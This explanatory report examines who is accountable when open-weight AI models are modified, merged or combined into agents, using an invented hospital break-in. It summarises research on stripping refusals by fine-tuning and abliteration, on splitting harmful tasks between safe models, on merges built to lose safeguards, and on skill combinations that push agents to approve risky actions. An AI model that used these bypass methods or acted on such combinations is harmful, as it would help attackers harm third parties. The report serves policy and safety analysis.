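# Accountability for safety when open-weight AI models are modified downstream

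## What is an open-weight model, and whose hands does it pass through?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run on their own computers and change. Its weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Many developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training and share the altered copy. If someone is then harmed, several parties might be accountable: the organisation that trained the model, the person who changed it, the website that hosts the copy, the company that built a product on it, or the person who used the product.

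Experts have not settled who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, found this unclear. Nine months later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still left the question open. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, wrote that framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

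### Weights, and what people do to them

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but the result is a set of files. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights (also called parameters) takes up about 140 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary external drive and costs almost nothing to copy.

People often call these models "open source", though most releases include less than the term implies. Open-source software comes with its code, under a licence that lets anyone study, change and redistribute it. Most AI developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with code for running them but not for training them, and their licence is restrictive. A few projects, such as OLMo from the research institute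 AI2, release far more. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that the weights matter most for governance, because a person needs only the weights to adapt a model to a new purpose.

The most common way to modify an open-weight model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new examples, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. This can be done without changing the original weights by training an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users load alongside the base model and that does nothing without it. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a guide for beginners, recommends publishing the adapter alone and naming the exact version of the base model it belongs to. The other option is to merge the adapter into the base weights and distribute one full copy. This is more convenient for users, but the change is no longer in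 a separate file that others can inspect or remove.

Merging blends the weights of two or more parent models into a new one. A sample entry in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the manual of the main website for sharing models, lists two parents, and the name of one shows that it descends from a third model, Mistral 7B. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. Using four bits per weight instead of sixteen shrinks the 140-gigabyte model to about 35 gigabytes, so it runs on much cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality. A person can also quantise a merge of two models that different strangers fine-tuned, then upload the result under a new name.

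### Who controls what

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, maps the parties involved, from chip makers and data suppliers to the final user. It followed a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with the code-sharing platform GitHub in April 2024. When somebody changes a model, the parties that matter most are the developer, the hub, the modifier, the integrator and the user.

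The developer has the most power over the model, and has it early in the process. It selects the training data, tests for dangerous abilities, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, writes the documentation, sets the licence and decides whether to publish the weights. It can also release the model in stages. According to its framework with Concordia AI, Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026: vetted security partners examined the model first, then the company widened access through an online service, and it released the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

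A model hub hosts the files and controls what visitors learn about them. It can scan uploads, restrict who may download a model, and remove one that breaks its rules. But much of what it can show about a model's origin comes from the uploader. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. An uploader there can name the parent model in the model card, a documentation page that accompanies the files, and the hub then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised version. But the model card is optional, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*.

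The modifier decides what to change, whether to publish the result and how honestly to describe it. Most of this work is harmless or useful. Srikumar and colleagues cite Meditron, a version of Llama fine-tuned for medicine, and other modifiers adapt models to languages that the large developers neglect. Modifiers range from hospitals and universities to individuals using pseudonyms, and the developer may never hear of them.

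An integrator builds a model into a product. It chooses which copy to use and what to connect it to. Those choices matter greatly when the product is an agent, a system that uses a model to pursue a goal by running commands, opening files or visiting websites with little supervision. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) describes a coding agent whose model writes a database command. Whether the command runs depends on the tools and permissions that the agent's builders gave it and on the access that the computer and the database allow. The integrator can also require a person's approval for risky steps, keep logs and add its own filter around the model. A product can therefore have safeguards even if its model does not refuse harmful requests, provided the integrator knows what it has downloaded.

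The user comes last and chooses the task. A user who wants to do harm can look for a product with weak controls, or skip the integrator and run a downloaded copy at home.

These positions overlap in practice. A company may train one model, fine-tune another and sell products built on both. A hub that runs models for its visitors, instead of only storing the files, can monitor their use much as an integrator can. Several parties may also be able to act against the same harm. Srikumar and colleagues give the example of sexual images made of people without their consent. Developers can screen the training data, modifiers can add filters, hubs can ban models made to produce such images, and application builders can detect and report abuse. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* assigns many tasks to two parties, one primary and one supporting. Drawing on earlier studies,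 Srikumar and colleagues note that a task several parties could perform may be done by none of them, because each has its own incentives and only partial information.

### Why nobody can take a release back

Unlike an open-weight model, a closed model stays on the developer's own servers, and the developer offers it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot make them private again afterward.

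| What the developer may want to do | Closed model on its own servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Switch off access for everyone | Delete its own copy and ask hubs to delete theirs; private copies remain |
| See how people use it | Read or scan the requests that pass through its servers | Inspect altered versions that people post in public; private use stays invisible |
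| Repair a flaw | Update the service once, for all users | Publish a new version that others may ignore |
| Stop a particular user | Close the account | Take legal action under the licence, if it can identify the user |

Deleting a model from a hub still has some value. Bengio and colleagues judge that it puts a significant barrier in the way of many casual wrongdoers, though a determined one can find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. Releasing a repaired version is less effective. On Hugging Face, a developer can mark an old model as superseded, which adds a link to the newer one on the old model's page, but products already running on the old weights keep using them. If many products share one base model, they also share its unrepaired flaws.

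Developers' inability to see how their models are used may matter even more for accountability, because it prevents them from noticing patterns of abuse or tracing an incident to its source. Tse and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as monitoring the altered versions that appear on model hubs and studying how people abuse comparable closed models, but concede that these do not fully make up for the loss. They also note that once a skilled team has stripped a model's safeguards and posted the result, people without that skill can download it.

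Closed models have weaknesses too. Users trick them into harmful answers, some providers let customers fine-tune them in ways that override refusals, and a provider rarely knows what a customer does with an answer. But when a provider finds misuse, it can close the account and correct the service the same day. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers and sells access to it has some of the same control. It has logs, accounts and an off switch, but they cover only its own customers.

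All this matters more because downloadable models are capable. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on a general capability index, against 368 for the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that a publicly available closed model had reached Kimi's level only 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days. The gap looks longer in cybersecurity, where *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compared Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with closed models. That comparison dates from October, before Moonshot had published Kimi's weights. Both comparisons exclude any stronger models that the laboratories have not released.

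### A break-in at a hospital

In an invented example, a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests and publishes the weights under a licence that forbids illegal use. An unpaid hobbyist removes the refusals and uploads the altered copy to a hub. A startup downloads that copy and uses it to build a coding agent that can run commands and access the internet. The startup sells the agent by subscription in the European Union and the United States, and one customer uses it to break into a hospital's network.

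Each step in this story is plausible. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report thousands of model copies on Hugging Face from which someone has deliberately removed the refusals. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

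Asking who is "responsible" for the break-in mixes three separate questions: who caused it, who had a duty to prevent it, and who must answer or pay for it. Buytaert's comparison with drink-driving helps to separate them. A drunk driver causes a crash. The bar that served the driver did not steer the car, but in many American states it can be liable if the customer was already visibly drunk, because it had a duty of its own. A driver who is over the limit but gets home safely has broken a duty without causing harm. An insurer may pay for the damage although it neither caused the crash nor had a duty to prevent it.

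In the hospital case, the customer plainly caused the harm by choosing the target and starting the attack. The others contributed in a weaker sense, since each supplied something the attack used. It is debatable how much the hobbyist's contribution should count. Thousands of similar copies were available, so the startup could have picked another one and the customer might still have got in. But every other uploader could make the same argument, and if all of them may rely on it, no one is accountable for the supply they created together.

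Duties apply before anything goes wrong, and they can differ between parties. The law might require the company to test how easily others can remove its model's safeguards, the hub to label altered copies, the hobbyist to disclose the change, or the startup to restrict what its agent can do on other people's networks. Buytaert would assign these duties according to control, so that each party answers for its own decisions. Whether existing law does anything similar depends on the statute and on whether it treats model weights as a product, a component or merely information.

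After the attack, the hospital wants its losses covered by whoever can pay, even if that doesn't match a tidy division of duties. The customer may have used a false name or have no money, and the hobbyist is unlikely to have much either. The startup has revenue, and perhaps logs that show what its agent did. The company that trained the model is probably the richest party in the chain, but it could no longer prevent the attack once it had published the weights.

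## What do downstream changes do to a model's safeguards?

In the hospital example, the hobbyist removed the model's refusals on purpose. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, and it can give a model dangerous abilities that the original lacked. These differences matter for accountability because a person who strips out refusals knows what the result will do, while a firm that fine-tunes a model to answer insurance questions may not know that it has made the model less safe. A person who trains a model to attack computers has added an ability that was missing from the model the developer released.

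One change can have several of these effects at once, so researchers try to measure whether a model complies with harmful requests separately from how well it can carry them out. For example, a model might comply with a request for malware but produce code that doesn't work, which is of little use to a criminal.

### Removing refusals on purpose

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned from a vast amount of text, some of which may explain how malware works. Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves most of that knowledge in place.

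Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief, describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat on just 10 harmful examples. Both models then complied with most harmful requests, including requests for malware and bomb-making instructions, which the examples had not covered. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 cost less than $0.20. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had exposed behaviour already present in the models rather than teaching them anything new. They got a similar result with examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful and that moderation tools did not flag, so a company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model cannot rely on screening their data.

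Many people now use abliteration, a method that edits a model's weights to remove its ability to refuse. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces the method to a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who discovered that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but has become far more accessible. Published tools now automate the process.

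In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether any open-weight model resists such changes. They altered 21 models in nine ways, some malicious and some well-meant. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful version that lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied more fully and were more specific and convincing. Every model scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack. The limit on lost ability matters because clumsy tampering can wreck a model. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the general test.

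The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* announced this in August 2026 as a finding about 21 of the most popular models. That description is generous, because none of them had more than 8 billion weights and five were versions of a single Llama model to which other researchers had added experimental defences. But Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests on two larger models, whose safeguards failed just as easily, so the results don't suggest that larger models are safer from tampering. A Llama model with 70 billion weights, the same size as the one in the hospital example, scored 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, against 0.83 for its 8-billion-weight relative.

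### Losing safeguards by accident

The 2023 experiment also tested whether fine-tuning can weaken safeguards unintentionally. When the researchers fine-tuned the same two models on popular, harmless datasets, both became more willing to answer harmful requests, although the effect was smaller than with harmful examples. According to Stanford HAI, datasets that train a model to be more responsive to users can have this effect.

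Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. After harmless fine-tuning, an 8-billion-weight Llama model averaged 0.35 on their harmfulness scale, compared with 0.85 after malicious changes. The 0.35 figure probably overstates what an ordinary company would see, because the researchers searched for the settings that did the most damage. A company would still need to test its own model to know.

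Often nobody tests a modified model's safeguards. Developers evaluate the model they release, but those results may no longer hold once a hospital has fine-tuned it on medical records or a startup has adapted it to write code. Since the developer may never hear of the new version, only the modifier and the integrator can check it before people use it. A modifier who wants to improve a model's medical knowledge has no particular reason to test how it responds to questions about explosives.

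### Adding dangerous ability

OpenAI studied the third effect on its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and at least a million dollars for computing, who could train the model much further but could not build one like it from scratch.

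The researchers first removed the model's refusals. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on general tests. Next they trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and another for cybersecurity, with a command line and 264 exercises from hacking competitions.

They compared these versions with o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

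The biology version improved substantially, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four main tests and trailed it on the other three. It generally did better than the open-weight models, though on some tests the gap was within the margin of error. Even after extra training on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, it did worse than human experts at that task.

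The cybersecurity version gained very little. Its score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Neither it nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals made no difference. Most of the model's failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach, and training on a few hundred hacking exercises did not fix them.

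OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that its safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI was judging its own product, and the study had gaps that could make the model look safer than it was. The training dataset was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools were basic. But the researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already get.

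That comparison with rivals was central to OpenAI's case for release. If equally capable models are already available, releasing one more adds little risk. But Wallace and colleagues warn against looking only at this added, or marginal, risk. If every developer compares its new model with the last one released, a series of small steps could take all of them past a dangerous level without any single release standing out. The hobbyist who points to thousands of similar uncensored copies is also arguing from marginal risk.

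### When the original is already dangerous

A year later, some attackers no longer needed to add hacking skill to an open-weight model, because a developer had already done so. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 against Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it had shared only with trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits, or working attacks on software flaws, without human help. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets out the results:

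| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full takeover of a program, on 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects | 4% | 6% |

GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored zero on the second test. In a separate trial, an Anthropic researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

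A success rate of one in eight can be enough for an attacker with a private copy of the target software, who can keep trying until something works. Wallace and colleagues point out that repeated failures on a live system are more likely to expose the attacker.

GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to stop this kind of use. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Removing GLM-5.3's restrictions altogether cost about $1,200, according to Vonk. Stokel-Walker reports that the model then complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it is worth looking at other evidence. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the safeguards did not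 stop the unmodified model from helping to develop exploits.

These results make it harder to blame the modifier alone. GLM-5.3's developer gave the model its hacking ability and released it with weak safeguards, so removing them changed less than the word "uncensored" suggests. The same edit would matter much more in a model that had reliably refused harmful requests.

The danger of an uncensored copy also depends on what the original model could do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a joint test of Kimi K3 by the US and UK AI safety institutes in July 2026. The most serious outcome was a model running code of its choosing on the target. Kimi K3 failed to do this in all 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. An uncensored Kimi K3 would have been a much weaker hacking tool than GLM-5.3 was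 a month later.

### How many uncensored models are there?

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to Stokel-Walker. That is about 3% of the 200,000 text-generating models it hosted a year earlier.

Other counts differ. WNYC put the number of abliterated models at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026) found 8,159 models with "abliterated" in their names in September 2026. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) gave a figure of about 7,000 in November 2025, but for models fine-tuned to lack safeguards. The totals depend on the search terms, so they do not form a clear trend, though the 2025 and 2026 figures are all in the thousands.

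They are also a poor guide to how many distinct models exist or how many people use them. If somebody uploads an altered model in several quantised sizes, a search may count each one. It will miss models whose uploaders removed refusals without advertising it. Models with the label may also still refuse some requests. The maker of one abliterated GLM-5.3 claims that it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

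### What the makers say

People who make uncensored models argue that removing refusals does not turn a model into a criminal tool. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. He calls the safety training of mainstream models "censorship".

Some uses of uncensored models are legitimate. Guézennec, who runs training courses in France, asks Claude and an uncensored model the same question to show his students what safety training does. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) presents two models for research and journalism. The company says it removed their restrictions on certain topics but kept their refusals of harmful requests, so a model described as "uncensored" may still refuse some requests.

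Security testing is a harder case, because testers need to write real attacks. A startup called Abliteration sells a version of GLM-5.3 without its built-in refusals for this purpose, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (商傳媒, 2026). The product still refuses to produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Anthropic evidently also sees a legitimate need, since its Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, as Baptista and Chen report. But Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to organisations it has vetted, whereas anyone can download an abliterated model from a public page.

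Critics object mainly to that open distribution. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the modified models to everyone. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, says he feels "a bit torn".

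The makers are right that a model's lack of refusals does not prove what its modifier intended, but some uploaders state a purpose. One describes a version of GLM-5.3 as built for offensive cybersecurity and claims to have tested it by generating ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. In October, Hugging Face removed another version marketed for attacks, but similar ones stayed up. Even these descriptions are ambiguous, because "offensive security" is also the usual term for authorised testing.

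### What is known about real harm

The clearest evidence of harm comes from image models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. According to the paper, offenders prefer these models because they run offline on the offender's own device, where others have little chance to moderate the content. Modification and open weights both contribute directly to the crime, and the images are illegal however the offender made them.

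For text models, Casper and colleagues point to versions that people have fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. Security researchers have also warned that cheap open-weight models make attacks easier. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported such concerns about GLM-5.2, which cost roughly half as much to run as comparable closed models. The same models also help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, so their overall effect on security is harder to judge than their effect on any one attacker.

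Tying a particular attack to a particular modification is even harder. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone has had more than 3 million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues note that an open-weight model often passes through many stages of modification and redistribution in different countries, which makes it difficult to establish who is accountable for a harm.

In the hospital case, investigators might be able to learn from the startup's logs what its agent did, and from its records which copy of the model it had downloaded. They would still have to find out whether the original model would have refused the same instructions. They could test the original with the customer's requests, but a refusal would not settle the question, because the customer could have reworded the request. If the original's safeguards were as weak as GLM-5.3's, rewording might well have worked.

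## How can models that are safe alone add up to a risky system?

The customer in the hospital example might not have needed an uncensored model or clever rewording. If the startup had built its agent on the original model, with its refusals intact, the customer could still have asked it to list the machines on a network, then find out what software each one runs, then write a script that checks a particular setting. System administrators make such requests every day, and a model that refused would be useless to them. The requests become an attack only when they are combined and used on somebody else's network.

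Risk can come from composition, where parts together produce a harmful result that none of them would produce alone. This can happen when someone splits a task between models, merges models whose changes interact, or gives a harmless model tools, data and permissions.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves formally that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose a forbidden result requires two abilities. Two agents that each have a different one will both pass a test for that result, but together they can reach it. Even careful testing of each component therefore cannot guarantee that the whole system is safe, though the proof does not show how often this matters in practice. Security engineers have long known this pattern from attackers who combine several minor permissions into a major one, and Spera does not present the mathematics as new. Spera works for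 a company and has a provisional patent on a related checking method.

### Splitting a task between models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) is an early systematic study of this problem. Leading closed models are capable but refuse harmful requests, while weaker open-weight models often comply but perform poorly. Many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. An attacker can give the difficult part to the strong model and the easy part to the weak one, without tricking either.

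The main experiment used 300 tasks that each called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote a secure program, and the weak model then added the flaw. In another experiment, an image generator that refuses to depict nudity drew a scene, and an open-weight generator altered it. To produce hacking scripts, the weak model generated related but harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples.

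| Task | Models | Success rate of the better model alone | Success rate of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a hidden flaw | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3% | 43% |
| Programs with a hidden flaw | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 50% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2% | 30% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 22% |

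The researchers also had single models carry out both steps. This helped little or not at all with the programs, so the gain there came from combining different models rather than from splitting the task.

The weak models were "safe", as the paper's title calls them, only in the sense that they were not very capable, and Mistral 7B was already succeeding a quarter of the time. Another AI model, GPT-4, judged the programs and scripts because expert graders would have cost too much. Jones and colleagues did not try hard to trick the strong models into complying, which might have worked better than combining strong and weak models.

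*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with newer models. It used 50 biology questions that models with strong safety training refused and weak models usually got wrong. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly, because it refused almost all of them. When a weak model broke each question into innocent-looking parts, sent those to GPT-5 and pieced the replies together, the score rose to 45%, and to 51% after the researchers trained the weak model to split questions better. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing would beat 1.3%, and the real gain is smaller than those figures suggest. Splitting helps an attacker most when a model's refusals are hard to defeat. Against some other models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary tricks worked better.

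An attacker can also combine models during training. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an uncensored Llama model on harmless chemistry answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about chemical weapons, this closed about 40% of the gap between the Llama model and a Claude model with its safeguards bypassed. After training, an attacker no longer needs the closed model, so its provider has no further queries from them to monitor.

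### Merging models

Merging is harder to inspect than splitting a task, because the original models are combined into a single set of weights. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed pairs of models to lose their safeguards only when merged. Two Mistral models gave harmful answers to 23% and 26% of test requests separately, and to 85% once merged. Merges of the unaltered models in the study stayed between 1.9% and 24%, so this is evidence that such an attack is possible, not that merging usually has this effect. The attack still complicates accountability, because a hobbyist could test both original models, find nothing unusual, merge them in good faith and publish an unsafe model that somebody else had designed.

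Accidental losses of safety seem to depend on the starting model. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merged models by adding either a harmless mathematics skill or an uncensored variant to three base models. Adding the mathematics skill did not make Qwen and Llama models less safe when tested on a fixed list of harmful requests. A Mistral model that already complied with 48% of those requests became less safe with either addition.

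The same study found that a model can pass a fixed safety test and still be easy to jailbreak. Qwen and Llama models with the added mathematics skill looked about equally safe on a fixed list of harmful requests. When the researchers wrapped the requests in publicly known jailbreak templates, which are standard texts for getting around refusals, the Qwen versions complied with 66% to 76% of them and the Llama versions with 22% to 24%. Much of Qwen's weakness came from the original model rather than from merging. But a modifier who relied on the fixed list would have published the Qwen version believing it was as safe as the Llama one.

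### Adding tools, data and permissions

Most AI products surround a model with other software, often called a harness, which gives it instructions, tools and memory and checks its work. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that governments focus too much on the model itself. They give the example of a US export-control order in June 2026 that led Anthropic to disable two of its models for several weeks. Anthropic understood the trigger to be a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Riegler and colleagues argue that the jailbreak involved a prompt and a task as well as a model, yet the government restricted the model.

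To measure how much a harness contributes, researchers planted nine security flaws in a program of about 550 lines and searched for them using a model with only 1.2 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. With pattern-matching rules, handmade test inputs and a tool that detects crashes, the full system found all nine. Without the handmade parts, the model identified two of the faulty lines but could not trigger any of the flaws.

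The researchers had tuned the system on these same nine flaws and concede that the perfect score is little evidence of how it would do on other software. A more awkward problem for their argument is that conventional tools did nearly all the work, and the one discovery credited to the model duplicated another component's. The experiment therefore shows that people can wrongly credit a model with what its harness did, but not that a weak model becomes dangerous in a good harness. The researchers also did not test whether a larger model would have needed one. AgentFlow, a separate project they cite, is better evidence for their broader claim, because the same model completed between 20% and 80% of 89 tasks depending on the harness.

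Their other experiment suggests that tests of single models can also exaggerate danger. Copies of the small model sent 225 attack prompts to GPT-4o and another 225 to Claude Sonnet 4. Automated judges counted 61% of the attacks on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude as successes. A researcher who read the supposedly successful answers found usable harmful content in 46% of the attacks on GPT-4o and none of those on Claude. The researcher judged the answers alone and didn't record each decision, but three automated graders using a published scoring guide also found a large gap between the models. A buyer who rejected every model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have turned down both and missed this difference.

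Users can also extend an agent by installing "skills", packages of instructions and code written by other people. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) took 651 skills that had each passed a check for dangerous sets of abilities, then applied the same check to all 211,575 pairs. The check flagged 22% of the pairs, for example because one skill could read files and the other could send data over the internet. A human review of 200 flags suggested that only about 18% pointed to a real risk, which would be roughly 4% of all pairs.

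Whether an agent acts on such a combination depends heavily on its model. When the researchers asked agents to download and run a suspicious program, Claude Haiku 4.5 began doing so in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. Installed skills gave the agent more ways to cause harm but did not make it more likely to comply. In a comparison that changed only the skills, compliance was highest with none installed.

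Skills can influence an agent's decisions in other settings, though. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) built test cases in which one skill's output feeds into the next step. Agents approved 15.7% of risky requests by default, but 27.0% when they had seen advice or audit findings that they could mistake for permission. When one skill located a target and another could act on it, the rate of harmful outcomes rose from almost zero to as high as 33.6%. Because these cases were designed for testing, the percentages do not measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

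### Should the integrator answer for everything?

In the version of the hospital case without the hobbyist, every supplier could truthfully defend itself. The developer could show that its model refused harmful requests in tests, and the maker of a network-scanning tool could show that the tool worked as described. But neither supplier had seen the model and the tool connected to each other and to the internet, with a customer giving instructions.

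Lawyers call it the many-hands problem when so many parties contribute to an outcome that none is clearly accountable for it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that disclosure by providers does not solve this problem, and that agents widen the existing knowledge gaps between model developers, those who build systems on the models and those who deploy the systems. Even an honest test report can mislead the next party. Riegler and colleagues point out that it covers what the developer could get the model to do with its own prompts and tools, and that someone with better ones may get more. They want developers to present such results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do and to publish the test conditions with them.

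One view is that the integrator should be accountable for the whole system, since only the integrator sees all of it. This view has merit because the startup chose the parts, set the permissions and could have tested the finished agent on a simulated network before selling it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over the components they use. Riegler and colleagues would also require whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do to assess it.

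The startup can see the whole system, but it cannot tell from a model's files what the developer left out of a test report, or whether somebody planted a weakness in one of the models it was built from. If the startup alone had to answer for such defects, suppliers would have less reason to look for them or disclose them.

Customers may also add to the system after the integrator has assembled it. A customer who installs two more skills creates a combination that the startup never sold. The startup could not test every combination in advance, since 651 skills form about 46 million groups of three. It could build in an automatic check like the one Wang and colleagues developed, which examines a new combination in under a millisecond but detects only ten dangerous patterns.

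### When the integrator is the attacker

The reply that the integrator is responsible works least well when the attacker combines the models, as in the situation Jones and colleagues studied. Nobody disputes that the attacker is responsible for the crime, but the hospital still has no one to recover its losses from if the attacker is unknown or penniless. Riegler and colleagues accept that attackers would ignore a duty to assess their systems. They intend the duty for honest evaluators, builders and buyers, and still consider restrictions on models necessary for everyone else.

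Model suppliers differ in what they can do about this. The provider of a closed model may see only the harmless part of the work, but it can look for patterns across many requests. Brown and colleagues describe fraudsters who used AI at each stage of applying for remote jobs under false identities. A single request for help with a cover letter looks ordinary, but a long series of them from one account might reveal the fraud. The researchers found such monitoring promising, though an attacker can spread requests over several accounts.

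The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor private copies, so it has to do more before release. It can test the model together with other models and tools that are already available, as Jones and colleagues recommend. They also recommend repeating these tests for as long as the model is in use, because each new release by anyone creates new combinations. Later tests are less useful for an open-weight model, though, because its developer cannot recall it.

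Holding suppliers liable for every harmless contribution would be unreasonable. In the programming experiment, the strong model only wrote sound code, and a rule that punished its provider for that would cover almost any useful answer. A narrower rule could require suppliers to test foreseeable combinations and act on misuse they can detect, but some victims would then have a claim only against the attacker.

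## When does the EU AI Act make the modifier responsible?

In the hospital example, the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, almost certainly gives the hobbyist no duties. Its chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, imposes duties on the provider, meaning the person or organisation that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. This is judged mainly by how much computing the change took, and removing refusals takes very little.

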